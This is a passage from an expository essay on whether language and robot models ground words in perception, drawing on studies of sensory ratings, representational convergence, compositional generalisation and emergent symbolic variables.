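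This suggests that images helped, but GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in much more than its training on images. On the stricter test, GPT-4 also closed nearly all of GPT-3.5's large gap for taste, and pictures convey little about taste. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) compared more closely matched models on 3,611 words from the same survey. These were GPT-4, which processes text and images, and GPT-4o, which also processes sound and video and is probably of similar size. Two random groups of ten people provided the human benchmark.

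| Sense | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Two groups of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Taste | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Touch | −0.10 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Inside the body | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Smell | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Vision | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.70 |

GPT-4o did much worse than GPT-4 on vision, despite having more kinds of input. In *Psycholinguistic Word Features*, Conde, González and colleagues (2025) also found that, among eight models, those that could process images did no better than the others on the visual rating. Adding images to a language model's training therefore doesn't reliably change how it answers written questions about sight. OpenAI has not published the details of either model's training, so outsiders can't say why GPT-4o did worse.

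The last column also shows how little people agree about taste and smell. Most words have almost no taste, so their ratings are close to zero and small differences between raters change their ranking. GPT-4 reached the human level of agreement on both senses.

### What the ratings miss

A model can have the relevant knowledge and still agree poorly with human ratings. People rated "lemon" 4.45 out of 5 for taste, and GPT-4o rated it 4.49. Conde and colleagues report that Gemma-2-9B, a small model from Google, rated it 0.01. Text about sour lemons is so common that the model's training data must have included it, so the model probably had difficulty turning what it had learned into a number.

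A training experiment fits this explanation. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, trained GPT-4o-mini further on people's ratings of 2,358 English words and tested it on 1,572 others. The match between its ratings and people's, across the senses and movement, rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training it on Dutch ratings instead raised the match for English words to 0.58. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, yet the match for movement also rose, from 0.11 to 0.35.

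Perhaps the model already had much of this information and only learned how to express it as ratings. Or the new ratings may have carried over from one feature to another, since people use their mouths on the things they taste. Either way, the model received only words and numbers. The ratings came from people who had tasted and touched things, so the extra training passed on the results of their experience but no sensor data.

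More recent models do better on ratings, though they use the knowledge differently from people. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one experiment, the models rated 751 nouns on 14 features, such as colour, touch, emotion and movement. The best model's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with people's, compared with an estimated 0.87 between groups of people. Larger models did better.

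In a separate experiment, the researchers gave the same models 293 abstract nouns and asked for whatever properties or situations came to mind. People often mentioned feelings and other inner states, whereas the models mostly produced associated words. The researchers then compared how often each type of answer came up for each word. The best model's agreement with people was only 0.38, against 0.97 between groups of people, and larger models did no better. Part of the gap came from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot, because versions without it were somewhat closer to people. The result shows that a model can rate a word's connection with emotion quite well and still make little use of that connection when it answers freely, but it doesn't show that models misunderstand concrete words such as "cup".

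### What people blind from birth know about colour

People who have been blind from birth also have to learn about colour from what others say. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (2019), Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny asked 20 blind adults and two groups of sighted adults (20 and 35 people) to sort animals by shape, skin texture and colour, and to rank them by size. The blind and sighted participants largely agreed on everything except colour.

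Blind people did not do best on colour, although sighted people found it the easiest feature to put into words. This is surprising if blind people learned about animals mainly by remembering descriptions such as "elephants are grey". Their mistakes suggested that they reasoned from the kind of animal instead. For example, they tended to give bats the texture of mammals and the shape of birds.

Two years later, Kim, Bedny and colleagues distinguished knowing facts about colour from understanding how colour works. Blind adults were less likely than sighted ones to answer "yellow" when asked the colour of a banana. But both groups expected two bananas or two stop signs to match in colour more often than two cars, and they gave similar reasons.

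Language therefore conveyed the principles of colour better than particular facts. A language model has the advantage on facts, because it has processed far more sentences about bananas than anyone hears in a lifetime. Blind people have the advantage that Harnad pointed to, since their other senses already ground many of their words. Their case shows that someone who lacks one sense entirely can still understand a great deal about what it detects, but it doesn't show how much someone could understand without any senses.

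### Comparing two spaces

Researchers can also compare a text-trained model with people without asking the model for ratings. They check whether the pattern of similarities among the model's word vectors matches the similarities people see among the things the words name. The numbers in the vectors can't be compared directly, because two networks may use different numbers for the same information.

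Suppose the vectors for three colour words in a text-trained model have the similarities in the second column below, and people judge the colours themselves to have the similarities in the third.

| Pair | Text-trained model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Red and orange | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Red and blue | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Orange and blue | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The model puts red too close to blue, perhaps because people write about both in connection with flags, cars and political parties. The correlation between the two columns is

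$$r=\frac{\sum(x-\bar x)(y-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum(x-\bar x)^2\;\sum(y-\bar y)^2}}$$

Both columns average 0.4. The model's values differ from the average by 0.2, 0.1 and −0.3, and people's by 0.3, −0.1 and −0.2. The products of these differences, row by row, add up to 0.06 − 0.01 + 0.06 = 0.11. The squared differences in each column add up to 0.14, so the correlation is 0.11/0.14, or about 0.79. Both columns rank the pairs in the same order, so the match is perfect if only order counts. Psychologists and neuroscientists call this method representational similarity analysis.

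Xu and colleagues applied the method to their ratings, treating a word's six sensory ratings, for example, as a vector. The GPT models' arrangement of words matched people's almost as well for the senses as for non-sensory features, but much less well for movement. Google's models matched people less well for the senses and for movement than for non-sensory features, and the two drops were about equal.

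Early evidence that text preserves the arrangement of colours came in 2021, when Mostafa Abdou, Anders Søgaard and colleagues compared vectors for colour words, learned from text, with a standard map of how people see colours. The two arrangements corresponded, more closely for warm colours than for cool ones. A year later, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested whether a model could connect such an arrangement to something outside ordinary text. After they showed GPT-3 what "left" meant in a small world drawn with typed characters, the largest version could often use "right" correctly there.

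### Are image and text models converging?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed that these matches would keep improving. According to their Platonic Representation Hypothesis, as networks grow more capable, they converge on a shared representation that reflects the world behind the data, whether they train on images or text. Optimists cite this hypothesis when they argue that a network's categories come from the world.

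Huh and colleagues compared vision networks with language models using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten nearest pictures in a vision network, and for its caption, the ten nearest captions in a language model. The score is the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. If the networks were unrelated, the score would average 10/1,023, or about 1 per cent. Actual scores were well above that, and they were higher for better language models.

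Two years later, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some of the other measures are biased towards large models. With these measures, two unrelated networks can get a positive score that rises with the length of their vectors. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances to score well by luck. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both problems by shuffling the pairs of items many times to find the scores chance alone would produce. After the correction, most of the convergence in the overall arrangement disappeared, but the agreement about near neighbours remained.

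You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, objected that this comparison had changed two things at once. The measure of neighbours counts only which items are close, while the overall measures also depend on how far apart items are. They built an overall measure that ignores distance by joining all the items into one network with the shortest possible links and counting how many links two models share. By this measure the convergence extended to the whole arrangement, but it weakened when they also required the distances to agree. In the example of the three colours, the model and people likewise agree on the order of the pairs but not on the amounts.

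The most serious challenge came from *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026), which argued that 1,024 pictures were too few to compare vision networks with language models. In such a small collection, the nearest picture to a car may be the only other car, so both networks choose it. With 15 million pictures, a vision network can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. The share of neighbours the two had in common fell from 13.5 per cent with 1,024 items to 0.8 per cent with 15 million. Between two language models, or two vision networks, the share stayed between 35 and 62 per cent.

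Koepke and colleagues had a model describe pictures in up to 500 words. Agreement between vision networks and language models rose with the length of the description up to 100 to 250 words, then levelled off at little more than half the agreement between two vision networks. The language models agreed closely with one another at every length, so they did take in the longer descriptions but represented them differently from the vision networks.

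Even 0.8 per cent is far above chance in a collection of 15 million, and agreement on broad groups held steady as the collection grew. Text therefore seems to teach a network that cars belong together and apart from cats, but much less about which cars look most alike. These finer similarities include pose, which a robot needs in order to grip an object.

### Would a matching structure be enough?

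Søgaard used such matches to argue, in *Grounding the Vector Space of an Octopus* (2023), that a learner can probably work out what words refer to from raw text alone. He reasoned that patterns in word use are much the same across languages, and similar to patterns in images, because they all reflect one fairly stable world. A system that had learned the pattern among words could then match it to the pattern among things to find which words refer to which things. If so, the octopus on the telegraph line could have learned what "coconut" refers to.

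The three colours show how this could work. Suppose we know the similarities in both columns but not which word goes with which colour. Of the six possible pairings, the right one gives a correlation of 0.79 and the others give at most 0.5, so we can find it by choosing the highest correlation. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, researchers have done this with real networks. With ten kinds of picture and ten words, they could check all 3.6 million pairings, and the best fit was sometimes entirely correct. An automatic classifier built on the same idea labelled 51 per cent of pictures correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Koepke and colleagues point out that such successes come from small, tidy collections.

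This partly answers the worry about swapping `RED` and `GREEN` in SHRDLU. The swap left the connections between symbols unchanged because the program had so few. In a large body of text, "red" is connected with blood and "green" with grass, so swapping the words would change these connections.

A much older objection still applies. In 1927 Bertrand Russell held that science tells us only about the structure of the physical world, meaning the pattern of relations among things, and not what the things themselves are like. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that this would tell us almost nothing, because any collection with enough things in it can be given any structure. For example, a spoon, a shoe and a cloud have the same pattern as the three colours if we assign 0.6 to the pair of spoon and shoe, 0.5 to spoon and cloud, and 0.1 to shoe and cloud. If grounding required only that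 some things be related in the right pattern, every model would be grounded in almost everything.

Researchers don't accept just any relation. They match the words with similarities that people judge or that a vision network computes. Such a match could easily have failed, so finding one is a real discovery about text. But the researchers chose visual similarity as the relation to match, and nothing in a text-only model singles it out from the many other relations with the same pattern. Søgaard's argument is stronger for a machine with a camera, which has its own visual states to match with the words.

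For such a machine, a few directly grounded words could resolve much of the ambiguity that the structure leaves. If twelve hues were spaced evenly around a circle, the pattern would match itself in 24 ways, through twelve rotations, each with or without a flip. Learning which hue is red would leave two of these, and learning a second hue would leave one, unless that hue is directly opposite red. Real colours are less symmetrical, since the strongest yellow is much lighter than the strongest blue, so the pattern alone might be enough to identify them.

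*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* describes a simulated learner that knew which pictures went with a small set of words. It then had to match two new words with two new pictures, using only how similar each was to the words and pictures it knew. It was right about 80 per cent of the time with 21 known words and about 90 per cent with 83, while guessing would give 50 per cent. It did better when it learned words in the order children do than in a random order. Choosing between two pictures is far easier than choosing among thousands, so 83 words would not be enough for a whole language. But the trend supports Harnad's claim that a small set of grounded words can support many others, and similarity gives them a way to do so without definitions.

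Words that a system has already linked to what it sees can help it link new words only where text and vision share structure. A robot that had learned "cup" and "bowl" through its camera might use patterns in text to guess which unfamiliar object is a jug, but it would still have to look to find out which way the handle points.

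## Can learned categories be combined as symbols are?

If a robot's words for cups, bowls and blue things all connected reliably to what its camera picks up, Harnad would say it had a list of labels but not yet a language. In his view, names become symbols only when rules combine them into descriptions. In 1990 he thought that networks could connect names to things but that "the crucial compositional property is missing". He therefore left the combining to a symbol system, relying on an argument published in 1988 for the claim that networks can't do it themselves.

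### John loves Mary

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that thought is systematic, as the ability to speak a language is. Any native English speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. Someone who has only memorised the foreign phrase for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" from a phrase book may have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Fodor and Pylyshyn's explanation is that the thought that John loves the girl and the thought that the girl loves John contain the same parts in different arrangements, as the two sentences do.

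Suppose a network represents "John loves Mary" by switching on a unit for John, a unit for loving and a unit for Mary. The same three units would represent "Mary loves John". Units for roles, such as John-as-subject and Mary-as-object, distinguish these two sentences, but they aren't enough when the network has to represent two facts at once. "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" switches on the same units as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". A unit for John-as-lover-of-Mary would help, but a network with such units would need roughly as many of them as there are sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite an estimate that English has about as many twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe.

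They accepted that an engineer could build a symbol system out of network units, just as engineers build computers out of silicon, but argued that the symbols would then explain the thinking and the network would only be the machinery. They gave less thought to a network that comes to work like a symbol system through training, because they saw network learning as tracking how often things occur together.

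Today's language models keep track of who loves whom through long stories, so networks can behave systematically. Whether they use something like symbols to do so is still an open question. The source of this ability also matters for grounding, because the models learn from text in which people have already combined the words.

### Recognising an animal from its description

Harnad's zebra example suggests testing whether a system can use a description to recognise an animal it has never seen. *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer* (Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling, 2009) describes a system that could do this. The system used a table, compiled by psychologists, of how strongly people associate 85 attributes with various animals. It learned to detect the attributes in pictures of some animals, then used the table to identify animals that were not in its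 training pictures.

In a simplified version of the calculation, the detectors give a picture a probability of 0.9 for stripes, 0.8 for hooves and 0.1 for living in water. If we treat the attributes as independent, the picture fits a zebra (stripes, hooves, land) with a score of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.65. It fits a tiger, which has no hooves, with a score of 0.16, and a dolphin with a score of 0.002. This method is very close to Harnad's scheme, except that people chose the attributes and filled in the table.

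CLIP and similar models need no table. Someone writes "a photo of a zebra", the text network turns the phrase into a vector, and the system picks the image whose vector is most similar. Researchers call this "zero-shot" recognition because nobody trained the system on a set of pictures labelled "zebra", but CLIP's training images surely included some with captions about zebras.

In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts from standard tests appeared in the training data, both in a caption and in its image. Across 34 models, performance on a concept rose steadily with the logarithm of that count. For example, if ten times as many pictures of a thing add ten points, the next ten points take ten times as many again. The pattern held when they removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test images. So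 most "zero-shot" successes are not evidence that a model can form the concept of a zebra by combining those of a horse and stripes, though they don't show that it can't.

Pairs of familiar things make a better test. A measure called pointwise mutual information compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

$$\text{PMI}(x,y)=\ln\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

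Pointwise mutual information is the logarithm of how many times more often two words appear together than chance would predict. If "cup" and "table" each appear in one caption in 100, chance would put both in one caption in 10,000, so if they share one caption in 1,000, the value is ln 10, or 2.3. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.97 between this value and the accuracy of CLIP models on artificial images of paired concepts. Accuracy differed by 14 per cent between the most and least usual pairings. Fodor and Pylyshyn would have expected this of a system that learns from co-occurrence. The word "cup" means the same thing whatever it is next to, but how well these models recognize a cup depends partly on how usual its pairing with the other object is.

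Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, worked out what a network's vectors must look like if simple classifiers are to cope reliably with every new combination. Under common training conditions, each vector has to be a sum with one part for each property:

$$z_{\text{blue cup}} = u_{\text{blue}} + u_{\text{cup}}$$

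Changing the colour must also move the vector at right angles to the direction it moves when the shape changes. Such a network needs only 30 parts to represent the 1,000 combinations of ten colours, ten shapes and ten positions.

Real networks represent combinations partly as sums. On a scale where 1 means a perfect sum, they scored between 0.4 and 0.6, while a random baseline scored between 0.12 and 0.42. Networks with higher scores also did better on new combinations. However, these combinations were new only to the classifiers. The networks themselves had already been trained on other images, and no one checked what those images contained. The most important result for grounding is that DINO, which learns from images without any text, showed much the same structure as CLIP, so the structure can't come from language.

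But a sum has no order, so a picture of a red square and a blue circle would give the same result, red + square + blue + circle, as a picture of a blue square and a red circle. The example of John, Mary, Bill and Sally has the same problem. Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that their framework leaves out how properties attach to objects. Harnad's example leaves it out too, because "horse and stripes" describes the same animal as "stripes and horse". A system could recognise every zebra by checking an unordered list of features, so the zebra test can't distinguish a system that combines symbols from one that only collects features.

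### The same words in a different order

Winoground, published in 2022, tests this with captions that differ only in word order, as "a dog chasing a cat" differs from "a cat chasing a dog". According to *Bridging the Gap Between Multimodal Foundation Models and World Models* (2025), it has 400 items, each with two images and two captions. A model scores how well each caption matches each image. It earns the text point for an item if it scores the right caption higher for both images, and the image point if it scores the right image higher for both captions. It earns the group point if it earns both of the others.

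A model that guesses earns the text point a quarter of the time. To earn the group point, it must score both correct matches higher than both wrong ones. Random scores put the four matches in any of 24 orders, and 4 of those orders meet this condition, so a model that guesses earns the group point one time in six.

Many early models struggled to beat these figures. CLIP's training helps explain why. The captions it has to choose among rarely contain the same words in a different order, so detecting a dog, a cat and a chase is enough to pick the right one, and CLIP isn't trained to record which animal is chasing the other. CLIP also compresses the caption into one vector before comparing it with the image, so the comparison can't use anything that vector omits.

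*BEiTScore* (2026) describes a newer kind of model that processes the image and the caption together. Both sizes of the model consistently beat chance on Winoground and outperformed some methods based on large language models. This is progress, but a model can beat chance and still often confuse a dog chasing a cat with a cat chasing a dog. Some later word-order tests were easier than they looked, because a model could reject an absurd caption without using the image. Winoground avoids this problem because each of its captions is true of one of the two images.

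π0.7 in effect took such a test when its instructions exchanged the places of the dishes and the rubbish, and it coped much better than earlier models. But its developers had started from a model that had already learned from a great deal of text.

### New pairings for a robot

A robot trained on a small set of demonstrations can fail to recombine what it has learned. In *Same Scene, Different Task*, Yang, Na and colleagues (2026) used four cubes and four plates in the same four colours, which allows sixteen instructions of the kind "pick the blue cube and place it on the green plate". They trained three vision-language-action models on only the four instructions in which the colours matched, so the training included every cube and every plate. In simulation, the models then succeeded in about 99 per cent or more of attempts at those four instructions, but in between 1 and 8 per cent of attempts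 at the other twelve.

The same thing happened on a real robot arm running π0.5, which succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts at familiar pairings and 9 of 60 at new ones. When told to put the blue cube on the green plate, it put the blue cube on the blue plate. The demonstrations fitted both following the instruction and putting each cube on its matching plate, so the training did not favor following the instruction.

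Yang and colleagues then changed the training. They paired a recorded scene with an instruction that nobody had demonstrated, and trained the network to derive from the two an internal state for the skill needed next, such as picking up the red cube. Someone had demonstrated that skill as part of another task, so the movement recorded there served as the target. Success on new pairings rose to between 64 and 84 per cent in simulation and to 43 of 60 on the real arm. When the task also required pressing a button at the end, success in simulation fell to between 32 and 63 per cent. The method relies heavily on its designers, who fixed the order of the steps and supplied the parts to be combined by having another model divide the recordings into named skills.

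The trouble seems to lie more in linking words to objects than in the movements. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026) describes a model called SmolVLA that trained on objects placed in three of five regions. It reached for the right object every time in those regions, but its accuracy collapsed when the objects appeared in the other two. It had apparently learned to connect an object's name more with a place than with the object itself. *Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW* (2026) reports that a separate module, which located the named object and guided the gripper towards it, raised success on new combinations by up to 75 percentage points on a real robot without any retraining. Longer instructions are also difficult. In *APT* (2026), π0.5 and a newer model both handled two familiar tasks well when the instructions came one at a time, even in new wording, but a single instruction that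 named both tasks was harder.

One result hints that robots' ability to recombine learned categories comes from language. When Yang and colleagues altered the image-and-language part of one model only slightly, it succeeded on 46 per cent of new pairings, compared with 8 per cent after full retraining. Full retraining had probably overwritten something the model learned before it was trained on robot data. The evidence is weak, though, because the other two models gained almost nothing from the gentler method.

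### Variables inside networks

Researchers have also looked for symbols directly inside networks. In the puzzle "tree pen tree, cup shoe …", the answer is "cup" because the third word in each group repeats the first. Solving such puzzles for any words seems to require something like algebra's variables, so that one pattern, A B A, covers every case. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, traced how the language model Llama3-70B does this. It uses attention heads, components that bring information from earlier in the text to the current position. Some heads in the early layers convert each word into a state that records only its place in the pattern. Heads in the middle layers work out which place comes next, and later heads retrieve the word that fills it.

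Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, asked where such mechanisms come from. They trained small networks from scratch on puzzles with the patterns A B A and A B B. To find out whether a network was using variables, they averaged its internal states at the third word over many A B A examples (call this *e*ᴀ) and over many A B B examples (*e*ʙ). They then altered the state *z* during an A B A puzzle:

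$$z \leftarrow z - e_A + e_B$$

If the network relies on a variable, it should now answer as though the pattern were A B B, whatever the words are. With 200 training examples this almost never happened, and with 100,000 it always did. With a vocabulary of 100 words, the swap worked 5 per cent of the time in networks trained on two patterns and 95 per cent in networks trained on ten.

Another of their experiments closely resembles the one with the cubes and plates. In training, some words appeared only in the A position and others only in the B position, and the test reversed these positions. Where every word kept to one position, the networks solved familiar puzzles almost perfectly but hardly ever solved the reversed ones, so they had learned which words go where and not the pattern. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 failed the reversed test, while networks with much larger vocabularies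 passed it. Yang and colleagues' robots were like a network with a vocabulary of four words that never change position. Their failure may therefore be due more to their demonstrations than to a limit on what such models can learn.

Li and Webb also removed the design features that seemed most useful for handling symbols, and the variables still appeared, even in plain networks with no attention heads. Fodor and Pylyshyn had attributed the limitation to the architecture, but these results indicate that it comes from the data. The two could fairly reply that a network with variables implements a kind of symbol system, which they always said was possible, though they expected that someone would have to design it.

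This evidence also bears on Gubelmann's claim that language models have no symbol grounding problem, since he agreed that finding an inner symbol system would reopen the question. Llama's variables have some features of such a system. However, a variable such as "whatever came first" isn't about anything until a word fills it, so the question becomes whether the words are grounded.

### Is the same true of networks trained on images?

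All of those networks learned from tokens, which are already separate and in order, unlike the contents of a camera image. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found a related mechanism in Qwen2-VL, a model that processes both images and text. When the model has to name the colour of a particular shape, it uses a code for the shape's position to retrieve the colour found there. The code doesn't depend on what the object is. When they swapped the codes of two objects, the model gave the other object's colour, with an effectiveness of 93 to 99 per cent in the relevant layers. They also traced the model's mistakes about which colour went with which shape to failures of this mechanism. But Qwen2-VL learned from text as well as images, so the result doesn't show which of the two led to this mechanism.

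Networks that learn from images alone give clearer evidence about a more modest ability, grouping the parts of an image that belong to the same object. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier to judge whether two patches of a photograph belonged to the same object, using a network's internal states for those patches. A classifier that always answered "no" would be right 72.6 per cent of the time.

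| Network | What its training rewarded | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 (large) | Similar vectors for altered versions of one image | 90.2% |
| Network trained on labels | The right name for the main object | 84.2% |
| CLIP | Matching images with captions | 82.9% |
| MAE | Filling in hidden parts of the image | 76.3% |

DINOv2's states distinguished two overlapping deer in one photograph. Removing the information about which patches belong together made the network perform worse, so the network was using it. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (2026) reports that this ability extends only so far across an image. DINOv2, which was trained without words, did better than the two networks that learned from labels or captions. MAE, also trained without words, did worse than both, so the result depends heavily on what the training rewards.

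With the right training, networks can learn from images alone which features belong to one object, which is enough to avoid confusing a red square and a blue circle with a blue square and a red circle. To tell a dog that chases a cat from a cat that chases a dog, a network must also represent the roles of chaser and chased separately from the animals that fill them. None of these experiments found such roles in a network trained without text. On present evidence, robots learn the things to be combined partly from their cameras, but get most of their ability to combine them from language. This could change, because variety produced the variables in Li and Webb's networks, and video can supply variety too.

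### How to tell learned from borrowed

An experiment could test this with simulated video in which one object strikes another and the struck object begins to glow, whatever the two objects are. During training, some kinds of object always strike and others, such as boxes, are always struck. The test reverses these roles. A network will pass if it has learned that the struck object glows, but not if it has learned that boxes glow.

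The researchers would train three networks of the same design from scratch on the same videos. The first would receive only the videos, the second would also receive true descriptions such as "the ball hits the box", and the third would receive the same descriptions shuffled among the videos. They would repeat this with more kinds of object, from a handful to thousands. If the video-only network passed the reversed test once there was enough variety, it would have learned to combine categories from sensor data. If only the network with true descriptions passed, the ability would have depended on language. To check the mechanism, the researchers could swap the network's internal states for striker and struck, as Li and Webb did for A and B, and see whether the wrong object glows in its prediction.

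As a last step, the researchers could teach the video-only network a few names and sentences, then show it two new collisions and ask which one "the box hits the ball" describes. If the network already represents which object strikes and which is struck, it would only need to learn which one is named before the verb and which after, and a few dozen sentences might be enough. The number of sentences it needed would measure how much it had learned from video.
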